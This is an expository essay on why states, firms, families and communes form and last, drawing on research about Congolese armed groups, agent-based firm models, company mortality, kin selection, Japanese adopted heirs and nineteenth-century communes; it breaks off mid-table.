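When the price of coltan rose, armed groups settled at the mines, mainly those near airstrips from which traders could export the ore, and taxed the ore as it left. When the price of gold rose, they settled in the villages where miners' families spent their income, taxed the food markets, and were more likely to set up a fiscal administration. Higher coltan prices made them more likely to dismantle such administrations in villages near coltan mines, presumably because taxing the ore was easier.

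A doubling of the coltan price also raised the chance that someone attacked a mine or its village that year by about 14 percentage points. The price rise led both to fighting over the mines and to protection for the people who worked in them.

Some of these groups came to look much like states. In 2017 the NDC-R, a militia with 2,377 fighters and administrators, controlled 108 villages and taxed 38,480 adults, about 16 for each of its members. It took censuses, punished theft, issued mining permits and ran monopolies on beer and cigarettes. It also charged businesses a 10% turnover tax, a rate it set to compete with the Congolese state's.

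Villagers gained from some of these rulers. Sánchez de la Sierra measured their welfare with an index of cattle purchases, weddings and the arrival of migrants. The index was 0.24 standard deviations higher under a militia than with no armed group in control, and 0.32 higher under an army unit, but groups from outside the area brought no clear gain. Armed groups may choose villages that are about to prosper, so he also compared villages that armed groups left after a 2003 peace agreement with villages where there had been no armed group. This comparison also showed a gain from militias and no clear gain from outside groups. The data come from people's memories of events up to about 20 years earlier, so they are probably better evidence of who ruled a village than of how well its households were doing.

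A higher price makes a place more worth taxing, but it also attracts rivals, who can shorten a ruler's stay. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of a short stay more directly. Until 2009 the FDLR, a Hutu-led Rwandan rebel group, controlled most of a district called Basile. It charged each household about $65 a year and ran courts, and armed groups attacked its villages about half as often as other villages. In 2009 the Congolese army and the United Nations sent about 30,000 soldiers against at most 4,000 rebels. By December the rebels in Basile had retreated into the nearby forest without a fight.

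The FDLR returned to raid its former villages. The chance that it would pillage one of them in a given year rose by 22 percentage points, from an earlier average of 4%, and its attacks remained more frequent for four to five years. Revenge explains little of this, since punishment attacks rose by only 4 points. Attempts at reconquest did not increase. The raiders used informants to find out who had money, and robbed richer households more often. Other armed groups' attacks on the same villages did not increase.

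The average pillage took goods worth about $5,500 from a village, less than a third of the $17,900 that taxes had yielded each year. Pillaging also did much more harm than taxing. A village's yearly chance of suffering kidnappings rose by 24 percentage points, and its chance of suffering rape rose by 18. The rebels had given up taxing, though it was more profitable, because they no longer controlled the villages. The first survey covered only 18 villages in Basile, but Henn and colleagues found a similar rise in independent conflict records.

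They also looked at a 2004 peace treaty that brought rebels into the army instead of driving them out. Violence did not rise in the villages concerned, but armed groups multiplied in later years, perhaps because the treaty had shown that rebellion could win a place in the army.

### How long states last

A state that has collected taxes for a few years may still not last. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer and colleagues (2023) studied the lifespans of hundreds of premodern states using survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study the risk of death. The risk of a state ending rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off, and some states lasted for millennia. In people, by comparison, the risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years, according to Washington State University. Even a state that ended after 200 years had outlived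 its founders by about seven generations.

The main data come from the MOROS database. The website Resilience reports that the study found a similar pattern in Seshat, a separate database of 291 polities, whereas an earlier study of 42 empires had found the same risk at every age.

The rise in the death rate is more informative than the levelling off. A death rate can fall simply because fragile groups end first, and this may also explain the level stretch after 200 years, even if each surviving state was still becoming weaker. The early loss of fragile states cannot make the rate rise, so either states became more fragile or the records are misleading.

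Missing records could make a state's risk of ending falsely appear to rise with age, because historians are more likely to overlook a state that lasted ten years than one that lasted three hundred. Suppose every state has a 1% chance of ending each year, but historians miss half of those that end within fifty years. The recorded states will seem to face a risk of about 0.6% a year at first and 1% after fifty years. CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, plans to improve MOROS by adding missing polities.

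The result also depends on what counts as the end of a state. In the strict version of MOROS, a state ends when it loses its sovereignty for more than 25 years. CSER also plans to record whether each ending was a collapse, a transformation, a conquest or a change of dynasty. A conquest could change a peasant's life far more than a new dynasty that kept the old tax collectors.

Scheffer and his colleagues propose that states gradually lose resilience, until a drought or an invasion that a younger state would have survived brings them down. They suggest several possible causes, including damage to the environment. In comments published by the University of Exeter, Scheffer adds that scarcity and perceived unfairness can still drive violence. Lifespans alone cannot show which of these causes was at work, and the researchers call for a search for mechanisms that operate over about 200 years.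 Modern states also differ in many ways from premodern ones, so the curve is a weak guide to how long any present government will last.

Some societies lasted much longer by reinventing themselves during a crisis. In such cases, it is partly a matter of definition whether the same state survived or a new one replaced it.

### States that nobody agreed to

In Olson's account, a state founded by conquest can be stable even though its subjects never agreed to it. This fits the definition of a stable group, which requires only that no member or coalition would gain by leaving, given how the others would respond.

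Suppose 100 farmers would each produce 1 a year without a ruler, but each keep only 0.25 under a ruler who taxes them at 50%. If together they could remove him and pay 20 a year for their own guards, each would have 0.8. But if the ruler can make a revolt so bloody that this gain is not worth it, no coalition of farmers has a reason to leave, and fear alone keeps the state stable.

Suppose instead that a revolt would do the farmers little harm if they all joined. Each farmer would still rather leave the risk to the other 99, so the revolt may never happen. Olson uses this to explain why rulers can survive while inflicting enormous suffering. But a coalition of all the farmers would gain by leaving, so this state is not stable in the sense defined here. It persists because its subjects cannot organise, and it may fall quickly if they find a way to.

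Small armed coalitions are often a greater danger to a ruler. Suppose three generals share the tax revenue, and any two of them can seize all of it. No division of the revenue is then safe from a breakaway pair, just as no division of 100 was safe among Anna, Ben and Carla. Olson observes that another stationary bandit often replaces a fallen autocrat, in which case the farmers go on paying much as before.

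The result may differ when no faction can defeat the others. Olson argues that this happened in England after its civil wars. By 1689 no group could impose its will on the rest or carve out its own territory, so they shared power through Parliament and protected themselves with independent courts and a Bill of Rights.

Subjects can also move away from a place, or move to one they prefer. In the Congo data, villages received more migrants while a militia or an army unit controlled them. Yet in the province where surveyors asked about legitimacy, villagers considered regional militias legitimate in only 20% of cases, compared with 75% for militias that their own village had formed. People may move to a ruler's territory because it is safer than the alternatives, without considering his rule legitimate.

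Some villages even invited their rulers in. According to one of the village histories that Henn and colleagues collected, a group of chiefs went to the FDLR's leaders before the 2009 operation to negotiate for protection. The rebels sent five or six fighters to each village and rotated them every week. Although the chiefs agreed to this, they did so in a region where other armed groups might attack an unprotected village.

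## Firms: how they form, break up and outlast their staff

Employees can usually resign, so a firm that wants to keep them has to offer more than they could get by working alone or for a rival. By contrast, villagers in eastern Congo often put up with an armed group because the alternatives were worse, and few could safely refuse to pay it.

Ronald Coase, who won the 1991 Nobel prize in economics, began asking why firms exist as a student in the early 1930s. His teacher in London held that prices did all the coordinating an economy needed, so Coase wondered why businesses paid managers to coordinate. Many Western economists also thought that Lenin could never run Russia as one big factory, yet the West had some extremely large factories of its own. Coase (1991) recalled in *The Institutional Structure of Production* that his answer, by the summer of 1932, was that it costs something to use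 prices. Buyers and sellers have to find out prices, negotiate, draw up contracts, inspect the work and settle disputes. Coase called these "marketing costs" in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), according to Essential Scholars (2023), a series on economic thinkers. Economists now call them transaction costs.

If ten furniture makers each need something from all the others, and every pair makes its own agreement, they need 45 agreements. If nine of them go to work for the tenth, they need only nine, and the employer can move someone from chairs to tables without negotiating again. But an employer who directs too many people makes mistakes, and at some size those mistakes cost more than the firm saves by avoiding separate contracts. According to Coase, a firm survives only if it coordinates work more cheaply than the market or another firm could.

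### Work that nobody can credit to one person

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz gave a different reason in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972). When two men lift heavy cargo into a truck together, nobody can tell from the weight loaded in a day how much each of them lifted. If they split the pay equally, each has a reason to let the other do more of the lifting.

This is the pot game with effort in place of money, so four people who share their output equally will all slack.

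Suppose a fifth person watches the crew and pays 1.2 to anyone who puts in their unit of effort, which still costs 1. Working now pays 0.2 more than slacking, so all four work and produce 8. The monitor pays 4.8 in wages and, if watching costs her 1, is left with 2.2. The five people then have 7 between them, which is less than the 8 the crew could have had if they had all worked unwatched, but much more than the 4 they would have had without her.

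Somebody also has to make sure the monitor does her job. Alchian and Demsetz proposed letting her keep whatever remains after she pays the wages. If she stops watching, output falls and she bears the loss, whereas a monitor on a fixed salary would be as tempted to slack as the crew. She also needs the right to hire and dismiss people and to sell her position.

This monitor resembles Olson's settled ruler, who also takes a share of what others produce and gains when they produce more. But Alchian and Demsetz insisted that an employer has no more power over a worker than a customer has over a grocer, since either side can stop dealing with the other. They expected profit-sharing to work best in small teams, and in professions such as law, where it is hard to judge the quality of a colleague's work by watching.

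### A team that grows until its best workers leave

Robert Axtell, a computational social scientist, built a model of teams that have no monitor. He first described it in *The Emergence of Firms in a Population of Agents* (Axtell, 1999). *Firm Dynamics and Labor Flows via Heterogeneous Agents* (Axtell, 2017) gives the fullest account.

Each agent decides how much of its time to work, from none to all. A team whose members put in a total effort of E produces aE + bE^β, where β is greater than 1. This gives joint work increasing returns, as when two people carry a piano that neither could move alone. If a = b = 1 and β = 2, two people who each work half the time produce 0.75 apiece separately, or 1.5 in total, but 2 together.

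The members divide the output equally. An agent's payoff is

(share of output)^θ × (free time)^(1 − θ),

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about income compared with leisure. Suppose two people both have a θ of 0.5. Alone, each does best by working 58% of the time, for a payoff of 0.620. As a team they work 42% of the time and get 0.670 each. If both worked 61% of the time they would get 0.727, but then either could gain by easing off. Free riding costs this pair a little over half of what they could have gained by teaming up.

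Axtell follows one team as it grows from four people, whose values of θ are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Anyone may join or leave. The table shows the payoffs of the two who care most about income and work hardest.

| Stage | Team size | Team output | Payoff, θ = 0.9 | Payoff, θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works alone | – | – | 1.30 | 0.98 |
| The four form a team | 4 | 6.74 | 1.32 | 1.21 |
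| A fifth person joins | 5 | 8.41 | 1.33 | 1.23 |
| A sixth person joins | 6 | 10.09 | 1.34 | 1.26 |
| A seventh joins and does no work | 7 | 10.09 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| The hardest worker leaves | 6 | 7.52 | 1.30 (alone) | 0.96 |
| The next hardest worker leaves | 5 | 5.80 | 1.30 (alone) | 0.98 (alone) |

When the fifth and sixth people join, the others work less, but output rises enough that everybody gains. The seventh cares more about leisure (θ = 0.55) and contributes nothing, so seven people now divide what six produced. The hardest worker can do better alone, so he leaves. Output drops, which makes the next hardest worker slightly worse off than he would be alone, and he leaves too. By then, two more members would be no worse off if they left.

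All six earlier members would have gained by leaving together without the seventh, so the team of seven was not a stable group. Axtell's agents cannot do this because each one moves alone and no team can refuse a newcomer. An employer who could hire and dismiss people could have kept the seventh person out.

Large teams also have trouble settling on a level of effort, because members respond to what their colleagues did in the previous period. If everyone has a θ of 0.7, a member works about 0.18 less for each extra unit of effort from the others. Suppose all seven members of a team work above the steady level by the same small amount. In the next period, each responds to the excess from six colleagues by working below that level by 6 × 0.18, or 1.08, times as much, and the swings keep growing. In a team of six the factor is 0.90, so the swings die away. Payoffs are highest at five members,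 only two fewer than in a team that cannot settle.

People who care more about income can sustain larger teams. When nearly all output comes from the increasing-returns part of the formula, the limit is about 2/(1 − θ) members, which is 4 when θ is 0.5 and 20 when θ is 0.9.

### Six million firms that keep changing

In *120 Million Agents Self-Organize into 6 Million Firms*, Axtell (2016) ran the model with about as many agents as the American private sector has workers. All of them start out working alone. Each month, 4% of the agents reconsider their jobs. Each of these agents calculates the best payoff it could get, and the effort that would take, in its present firm, in the firms where its two to six friends work, and in a new firm of its own. It then chooses the option with the highest payoff. Each firm then produces and divides its output.

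After a while the totals settle down:

| | Model | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | about 6 million | 5.7 to 6 million |
| Average number of workers | about 20 | about 20 |
| Workers in the largest firm | about 1 million | about 1.3 million |
| New firms a month | about 100,000 | about 100,000 |
| Workers changing employer each month | just over 3 million | nearly 3 million |

These totals stay nearly level while individual firms and jobs keep changing. Every firm in the model eventually ends. Real firms, even large ones, also come and go quickly. More than 65% of the 5,000 largest American firms in 1982 no longer existed as independent companies by 1996.

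The distribution of firm sizes is stable too. In both the model and the US data, firms with at least 1,000 workers are slightly less than a tenth as common as firms with at least 100, and the same ratio holds for most other tenfold differences in size. Science News reports that Axtell found this pattern almost unchanged over ten years of US data, although individual firms "migrated up and down" within it.

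The 2017 version lists 36 such matches with real data, most of it American, but they are not independent tests. Axtell chose the model's settings to fit the data, supplied the size of the workforce as an input, and set the length of a month so that the time people stay in a job would match the real figures. Closures must equal openings once the total number of firms is steady. The model also slightly overstates how many young firms survive and has too few people leaving their jobs. It has no prices, products or new technology.

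The changes that break the match provide stronger support. If agents choose employers at random, no firm reaches ten workers. If they choose employers sensibly but effort at random, the pattern of many small firms and a few huge ones disappears. If firms pay people in proportion to their effort, one giant firm forms, because nobody can do better outside it. The last result supports Alchian and Demsetz. Free riding limits the size of firms in the original model, and people can free ride because the firm does not pay them in proportion to their effort.

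Paying people in proportion to their effort would still leave some waste. *Non-Cooperative Dynamics of Multi-Agent Teams* (Axtell, 2002), which uses an earlier version of the model, shows that teams of any size can settle if they pay this way. But in a very large team of people with a θ of 0.5, each would work half the time, when all would be better off working two thirds of it, because each ignores how much their own effort raises what their colleagues' effort produces. If a team pays partly by effort and partly in equal shares, there is again a size above which it cannot settle.

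Although firms constantly break up, Axtell's agents all do better than they would alone, and most do better than they would in settled teams of people like themselves. However, they change jobs without cost and are never unemployed, so the model leaves out much of the harm that a closing firm does to its staff.

Axtell also suggests in the 2002 paper that software programs buying goods for different owners could band together to get a bulk discount. On his analysis, such groups could form and dissolve as firms do unless they could credit each program with its contribution.

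### Members who overlap

Axtell's agents look only one period ahead, so the threat of later punishment cannot make them work. Real employees look further ahead, but they know they will retire, and the earlier argument about repeated games suggests that a known last round destroys cooperation. Jacques Crémer showed in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (1986) that a group can avoid this if its members do not all leave together.

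Suppose a group always has one young member and one old one. At the end of each period, the old member leaves, the young one becomes old, and a recruit joins. Working takes effort worth 3 and gives each member a benefit worth 2. The old member rests. A young member who works therefore loses 1 now but gains 2 in the next period, when the recruit works.

The group needs a rule: a young member works unless the old member broke the rule when young. Someone who shirks gets 0 now and 0 later, because the next recruit will also rest. Someone who works gets −1 + 2δ. Working is at least as good when

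−1 + 2δ ≥ 0, that is, when δ ≥ 1/2.

The recruit has good reason to carry out the threat. Resting beside a past shirker saves the recruit 1, and since the rule calls for it, the recruit can still expect 2 in old age. Work resumes in the next period, whereas permanent punishment in the pot game also left people who had never cheated worse off. But recruits have to know whether the old member worked and, if not, whether the rule excused it. Otherwise, a recruit may punish someone who rested only to punish a shirker.

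Seniority pay can work this way. Junior staff accept less pay than their work is worth because they expect to be paid more than it is worth later, when the firm will have new juniors.

A young member might try to avoid the cost by resigning, resting for a period and then recruiting someone to a new group. This fails only if potential recruits treat the founder of a breakaway group like a shirker, or prefer to join the old group. The old group's stability therefore depends on the choices of potential recruits.

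Cooperation also depends on the group having no known end. If everyone knows that the group will close after period 20, the recruit who arrives in that period will have no successor and so rests. The previous recruit expects this and rests too, and so on back to the first period, as in any repeated game with a known last round. If the closing date is uncertain, cooperation can survive. Members who value the next period at 0.9 of this one will still work if the group has at least a 56% chance of reaching it, since 0.9 × 0.56 is about 1/2.

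Michihiro Kandori extended the argument to a much wider range of games in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (1992). If members stay long enough, overlap for long enough and are patient, a version of the folk theorem holds. Like the original theorem, it also allows a lasting group to settle into arrangements that are bad for its members.

### A name that the owner can sell

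The old members in Crémer's model do no work, which is tolerable if they only rest. But an owner near retirement can do damage by cheating customers. The economist David Kreps suggested in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990) that the firm's name gives such an owner a reason to behave well.

Suppose customers pay a builder 10 a year for work whose quality they can judge only afterwards. Good work costs the builder 6 and shoddy work costs 2, so she earns 4 in an honest year and 8 in a year when she cheats. After one bad job, nobody will hire a firm with that name again. If she retires at the end of the year and the firm closes, she gains 4 by cheating. Customers who know she is about to retire will not hire her, and if they know the date well in advance, they will not trust her in the earlier years either, as happened in the group with a known end.

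Now suppose she can sell the firm, and customers will trust whoever owns a name with a clean record. A buyer gets 4 a year from honest work and can sell the name in turn, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the name is worth 4/(1 − 0.9), or 40. The sale is a year away, so it is worth 36 to her today. If she cheated, she would gain 4 but lose that 36. Any sale price above 4.44 would keep her honest. Each later owner faces the same choice, so the firm can go on doing good work even if nobody owns it for long.

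One weakness in this argument is that an incompetent builder can also buy a good name and profit from it for a while if customers do not notice the change of owner. Steven Tadelis's *What's in a Name? Reputation as a Tradeable Asset* (1999) showed that the market cannot reserve good names for good owners. If only competent people bought good names, customers would trust those names so much that incompetent people would want to buy them too. A name is therefore some evidence of quality, but weaker evidence if it may have been sold.

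An owner who may sell the firm has a reason to protect its value, but the staff do not, because they get no share of the price. In Alchian and Demsetz's account, the monitor can sell her position for more if the crew has worked well, so she has a reason to make sure they do. Some family firms give the owner a similar incentive without a sale, because an heir takes over the name and its income.

### How long listed companies last

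In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) measured how long firms last, using data on 26,561 companies that traded on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when its sales first appeared in the database and as dead when it stopped reporting them.

Half of the companies had disappeared after about ten years. Leaving out companies that still existed in 2009 gives a half-life of seven years, which is too short because it excludes the most durable companies. Three methods that include the surviving companies give 10.5, 10.8 and 11.9 years. Among the companies that entered in 1975, half had disappeared after almost 12 years.

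Many employees leave a listed company before it disappears. In 2010, the median American worker had been with their employer for just over four years. But a listed company usually disappears before someone who joins it at 20 reaches retirement.

A company's risk of disappearing was about the same at every age, except in the first few years, when it was lower. Daepp and colleagues suggest that the money companies raise when they list on a stock exchange protects them for a time. Other researchers had predicted a higher risk for young firms, because they lack experience and contacts, or for old firms, because they accumulate rules or specialise in things customers stop wanting.

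Even if the death rate is level, an individual company's risk of dying may change with age. Companies that started larger tended to last longer, so the weaker ones should die first and the rate among the survivors should fall. If the rate stays level instead, individual companies may be getting more fragile as they age. A level rate would also fit some mixture of learning and decay.

Across all American firms, most of which are small and unlisted, survival becomes more likely with age, as Axtell notes. The two findings are compatible because a company has usually been through its riskiest years before it lists, and the stock market data only cover the years after listing.

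"Death" also covers very different events:

| How the company left the database | Share |
|---|---|
| Merger or acquisition | 45.1% |
| Other | 28.0% |
| No longer listed | 15.2% |
| Bankruptcy | 4.5% |
| Liquidation | 3.5% |
| Taken private | 2.8% |
| Three rarer causes together | 1.2% |

Bankruptcy and liquidation together account for only 8% of the exits. If only these counted as the end of a company, and the risks were independent, the half-life would be about 125 years instead of ten. That estimate is too high, because the "other" category may hide failures and some companies sell themselves because they are about to fail. If we count mergers as survival and all other exits as ends, the half-life is about 18 years.

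Daepp and colleagues connect the mergers to Coase's argument. When the costs of using the market change, two firms may profit from merging, or one from splitting, even if neither has failed. For the staff, much depends on whether the new owner keeps the old firm's promises. Suppose the young period in Crémer's group lasts ten years. If the group has only a 50% chance of surviving that long, even a perfectly patient recruit will barely be willing to work. If mergers do not break the promise, the chance rises to about 68%, and a recruit has a clear reason to work.

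### The old firms we notice

Some firms have lasted for centuries, especially in Japan and Europe. Concluding from them that firms in general are long-lived would be survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by its surviving members.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021) reports that only 19 of 1,513 British companies from 1948 survived the next 70 years. If every company had faced the same risk each year, and half of those remaining had disappeared every ten years, about 12 would have survived by chance. So if the 19 survivors turned out to be cautious about debt or loyal to their staff, we couldn't tell whether those traits helped without knowing how common they were among the other 1,494.

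Even an ordinary count of living firms makes them look more durable than they are. The United States has about 6 million firms and 100,000 close each month, so the average firm lasts about 60 months, or five years. Yet Axtell puts the average age of existing firms at about 14 years. The figures come from different surveys, but we should expect a gap in this direction, because a firm that lasts fifty years appears in fifty annual counts, while one that closes within a year appears in at most one.

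A constant risk of ending cannot explain the very oldest firms, however. Daepp and colleagues calculate that if 100 million companies each had about a 10% risk of ending per year, some 4,500 would last a century and none would last two. But with their own half-life of ten years, nearly 100,000 would last a century and about 95 would last two. Neither rate could plausibly produce Kongo Gumi, a Japanese company reputedly founded in 578, which went into liquidation in 2006 when another company bought its assets. A few firms must face a much lower risk than the rest. Data on listed companies support this, since more of them reach a great age than a constant risk would predict.

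## Families, and communes that shared like families

Kongo Gumi was a family business for nearly all of its history. Relatives who work together can free ride as easily as colleagues, but they also have a stake in one another's success. Hamilton's rule, which bore on Muir's half-sister hens, shows when that stake is large enough for helping to evolve. The biologist W. D. Hamilton wrote it in 1964 as

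rb > c,

where c is what helping costs the helper and b is what the relative gains, both counted in surviving offspring. Relatedness, r, is roughly the chance that a gene in one of them has an identical copy in the other because both inherited it from a recent ancestor. It is 1/2 for a parent and child, as for full siblings, and 1/8 for first cousins.

Suppose a bird can either raise one more chick of her own or help her sister raise three more. If a rare gene makes her help, her own chick would have had an even chance of inheriting it, so helping loses half a copy on average. Her sister carries the gene with probability 1/2 and passes it to half of her chicks, so the three extra chicks carry 0.75 copies on average, and helping spreads. If the two birds were half-sisters, the extra chicks would carry only 0.375 copies, and the gene would die out.

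The rule also applies to the pot game if we treat its payoffs as offspring. A contributor loses 0.5 and the other three players gain 1.5 in total, so selection favours contributing when r is above 1/3. Four full siblings would therefore contribute, but four half-siblings would not. Clones have the maximum r of 1, and identical copies of an AI program might resemble them.

### Why relatives still quarrel

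Robert Trivers showed in *Parent–Offspring Conflict* (1974) that even a mother and her child should disagree about how much she gives. She is equally related to all her offspring, so she does best when their combined gain is largest. Each offspring is fully related to itself but only half related to a full sibling, so it counts a sibling's loss half as much as its own.

Suppose each week that a ewe nurses her lamb improves its prospects but leaves her weaker, which costs her next lamb 5.

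| Week of nursing | Gain to this lamb | Cost to the next lamb | Combined gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The ewe does best to stop nursing after two weeks. If her next lamb will have the same father, the present lamb counts the next one's loss as 2.5 a week, so it wants a third week of nursing. If the father will be different, it counts the loss as only 1.25 a week and wants all four weeks, by which time nursing has produced no net gain for the two lambs combined. Close kinship therefore reduces destructive competition but does not end it.

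### Property that outlives its owner

A family can hold land for longer than any member lives if it has rules about who belongs and who inherits. Descent rules settle who belongs. If people count only their father's line, everyone belongs to exactly one lineage, and that lineage can own a field. Counting both parents' lines places everyone in several overlapping sets of kin, which makes it much less clear who owns the field.

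Inheritance rules determine whether a family's land is divided or kept whole. Suppose a family has 40 hectares, each father has two surviving sons, and a household needs 8 hectares to live. If each generation divides the land equally, the great-grandsons get 5 hectares each, too little to live on. Leaving everything to one son keeps the farm whole but gives the other good reason to contest the will.

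A single line can also run out of heirs. If every head of the family has three surviving children, and boys and girls are equally likely, one head in eight has no son. A farm that passes only from father to son then has about a 26% chance of staying in the line for ten generations.

Kinship weakens as a lineage grows. Fourth cousins, who share a pair of great-great-great-grandparents, have an r of 1/512. Under Hamilton's rule, one of them should make a sacrifice only if the other gains more than 512 times what the first loses. A lineage of several hundred distant cousins must have some other reason to cooperate.

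### The clan and the corporation

*Cultural and Institutional Bifurcation* (Greif and Tabellini, 2010) compares how the Chinese clan and the medieval European city sustained cooperation. A clan was a hierarchy of kin whose members kept their promises largely because they felt morally bound to one another and cared about their reputation among relatives. Townspeople cooperated with people outside their families. Their moral ties were weaker but extended beyond kin, and they relied more on external enforcement.

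*The clan and the corporation* (2017) argues that cooperation is easiest to sustain within groups people identify with, because members who feel committed need less policing. The corporation in the title is an association whose members need not be related, such as a guild or a self-governing town, and is the European counterpart of the clan.

A clan can spend less than an association of strangers on making people keep their promises, but the association can choose its members from a whole town. Suppose a joint project is worth 10 to each participant, and the clan spends 1 per member on enforcing promises while the association spends 3. Clan members end up with 9 each and the strangers with 7. If the wider choice of members raises the value of the association's project to 13, its members end up with 10 each, which is more than they would get in the clan.

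People may still stay in their clans. Where nearly everyone belongs to one, a person who leaves finds few strangers to join and no courts experienced in settling disputes between strangers. Nobody gains by leaving alone, although a large enough coalition might gain by leaving together. Greif and Tabellini likewise argue that loyalty groups sustain themselves through feedback, which would explain how two societies could keep cooperating in different ways for a thousand years.

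The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who wrote a book on the subject with them, dates the split to the Middle Ages. In remarks excerpted in the Conversable Economist's *Interview with Joel Mokyr* (2026), he says that Europe and China differed little around the year 800, and that extended kin groups then declined in Europe. The book presents the clan and the corporation as key causes of the two regions' later economic and political divergence, but this is hard to establish from a single pair of civilisations. Bocconi University's summary of the book, *Why Europe and China Took Different Paths*, also contrasts Europe's many competing centres of power with China's centralised state, and this difference alone could have produced some of the same results.

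### Adopted heirs in Japan

Clans recruit mainly through births, so they have little choice of heirs. Japanese families without a suitable son got around this by adopting a grown man. Under the law of the Edo period, which ended in 1868, a household's property had to pass whole to one designated man who bore the family name, and a family with no such man could lose everything to the state or to distant cousins. Adult adoption survives in Japan, where registries recorded 83,505 adoptions in 2004, 82,175 of them of adults.

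In *Adoptive expectations*, Mehrotra, Morck and colleagues (2013) examined how this custom affects family firms. They used data from 1962 to 2000 on 1,367 non-financial companies that had listed on Japanese stock exchanges by 1970. They grouped adopted sons with sons-in-law, whom business families often chose through arranged marriages. The table shows average yearly operating income as a share of the value of the firm's assets.

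| Who ran the firm | Return on assets |
|---|---|
| Its founder | 7.12% |
| An adopted son or son-in-law | 5.81% |
| A biological heir | 4.57% |
| A salaried manager, with the family still a major shareholder | 3.75% |
| Managers with no founding family involved | 4.24% |

Part of the gap reflects differences in industry, size, age and debt. After allowing for these, firms run by adopted heirs and sons-in-law earned 0.56 percentage points more than firms run by biological heirs. Those run by biological heirs earned 0.34 points more than firms without a founding family. This is surprising because studies of other rich countries have linked inherited control to poor results.

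Because successful families might find it easier to attract good sons-in-law, Mehrotra and colleagues compared each firm's results in the two years before and after a change of control. Among 425 successions, control went to a biological heir in 242, to an adopted son or son-in-law in 42, and to a salaried manager in 81. In the other 60, the family sold its stake. Return on assets rose by 2.23 percentage points more when an adopted son or son-in-law took over than when a biological heir did.

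That is nearly half of the average return in the whole sample, which is a large effect to infer from 42 successions. When the researchers separated adopted sons from sons-in-law, the adopted sons' lead over biological heirs was 0.62 points, which could be due to chance. The evidence therefore supports recruiting heirs in general more strongly than adoption in particular.

The recruits were probably more able than biological heirs, since they were twice as likely to hold a degree from a university that admits on merit alone. The custom may also improve the sons who do inherit, because families can pass over the weakest and the rest know they could be passed over too. Salaried managers may also work harder if the owner might one day make them his heir. Mehrotra and colleagues could not tell how much each of these effects matters.

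All but two of the adopted heirs also married a daughter of the family, so the patriarch's grandchildren could still inherit the firm. The patriarch is as closely related to his daughter's children as to his son's. But a son who loses the firm is only half as closely related to his sister's children as to his own, which puts him in the same position as the ewe's lamb. By Hamilton's rule, he should step aside willingly only if his brother-in-law would make the firm worth more than twice as much as he would himself.

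Some families accept that conflict repeatedly. Osamu Matsuda was a 28-year-old bank employee when he married into the family that owned Suzuki Motor and took the Suzuki name. He was the fourth adopted heir in a row to run the firm. He later chose his own son-in-law over his biological son, saying the son-in-law was more capable. Mehrotra and colleagues cite an anthropologist's account of a mother in another family who could hardly bear to see her son passed over.

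Families kept control, or at least a large stake, in 86% of the 425 successions. If every later succession carried the same risk, half the families would sell out within four or five successions, or about eighty years if each heir runs the firm for about 18 years. These are successful listed firms, so 86% is presumably too high for family businesses in general.

Members of such a family seldom dwell on breaks in its bloodline. According to the same anthropologist, a patriarch asked about his lineage points to the tablets on the household altar and counts everyone named there as a direct ancestor, including men adopted generations ago. The family survives as the same group because its members follow its rule of succession, even when a new head has no blood tie to the old one.

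### Communes with and without religion

Adopted heirs join an existing family and can expect to inherit its property. The founders of American communes tried to share land and work among people who mostly had no family ties, and most of the communes did not last long. Members of a commune that feeds everyone equally are in a public goods game every day, because each gets the same share however much they contribute.

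Religious communes lasted much longer than secular ones. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) cites a count of 143 communes that operated between 1776 and 1900. After ten years, 63% of the religious communes still existed, compared with 17% of the secular ones. If the yearly risk of ending was constant, the half-life was about 15 years for religious communes and 4 years for secular ones. Listed companies fall in between, with a half-life of about ten years.

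Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested the theory of costly signalling on 83 nineteenth-century communes. According to this theory, demands on members help a group because only committed people will put up with them. They recorded each commune's demands, such as rituals, giving up certain foods or possessions, and limits on contact with outsiders.

Sosis (2003), in *Why aren't we all hutterites?*, a paper named after a Christian group that lives on communal farms, models how demanding a ritual must be to keep free riders out. In a simple version, membership is worth 10 to anyone, and each hour of daily worship subtracts 3 for a sceptic but only 1 for a believer, who finds meaning in it. If the group requires three hours, a sceptic still gains 1 by joining. If it requires four, a sceptic would lose 2 and stays away, while a believer still gains 6. The four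 hours take away 40% of what each believer gets from the group, but without them sceptics would join and the benefits might disappear.

The religious communes imposed more than twice as many demands as the secular ones, and religious communes that demanded more tended to last longer. Sosis and Bressler found no such link among secular communes. The model could explain this difference. If giving up coffee is as hard for a devoted socialist as for a free rider, a rule harsh enough to keep out the free rider also keeps out the socialist.

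Sosis and Bressler draw on the anthropologist Roy Rappaport, who argued that religious rituals express beliefs that no experience can disprove. A secular commune promises a better life now, and its members can see whether they have one. Bader and colleagues describe a similar argument by the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge, that religious communes put off the risk of failure until the next life. A member who expects a reward after death also has no last round in which they would gain by no longer cooperating.

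Bader and colleagues doubt that religion directly affects survival. They used two directories of modern American communes, from 1995 and 2000, and traced what happened to 454 groups. Of these, 85 had disbanded, and 86% of the religious communes had survived, compared with 78% of the others. They then estimated the effect of each characteristic with the others held constant, using the 233 communes with complete records. The table shows these estimates converted into changes in the odds of surviving the five years.

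| Characteristic | Odds of survival multiplied by | Distinguishable from no effect? |
|---|---|---|
| The commune owns all its land | 2.5 | yes |
| Twice as many members | 1.4 | yes |
| One year older | 1.08 | yes |
| Religious | 1.5 | no |
| Charges a fee to join | 2.0 | no |
| Requires members to share income | 0.45 | no |

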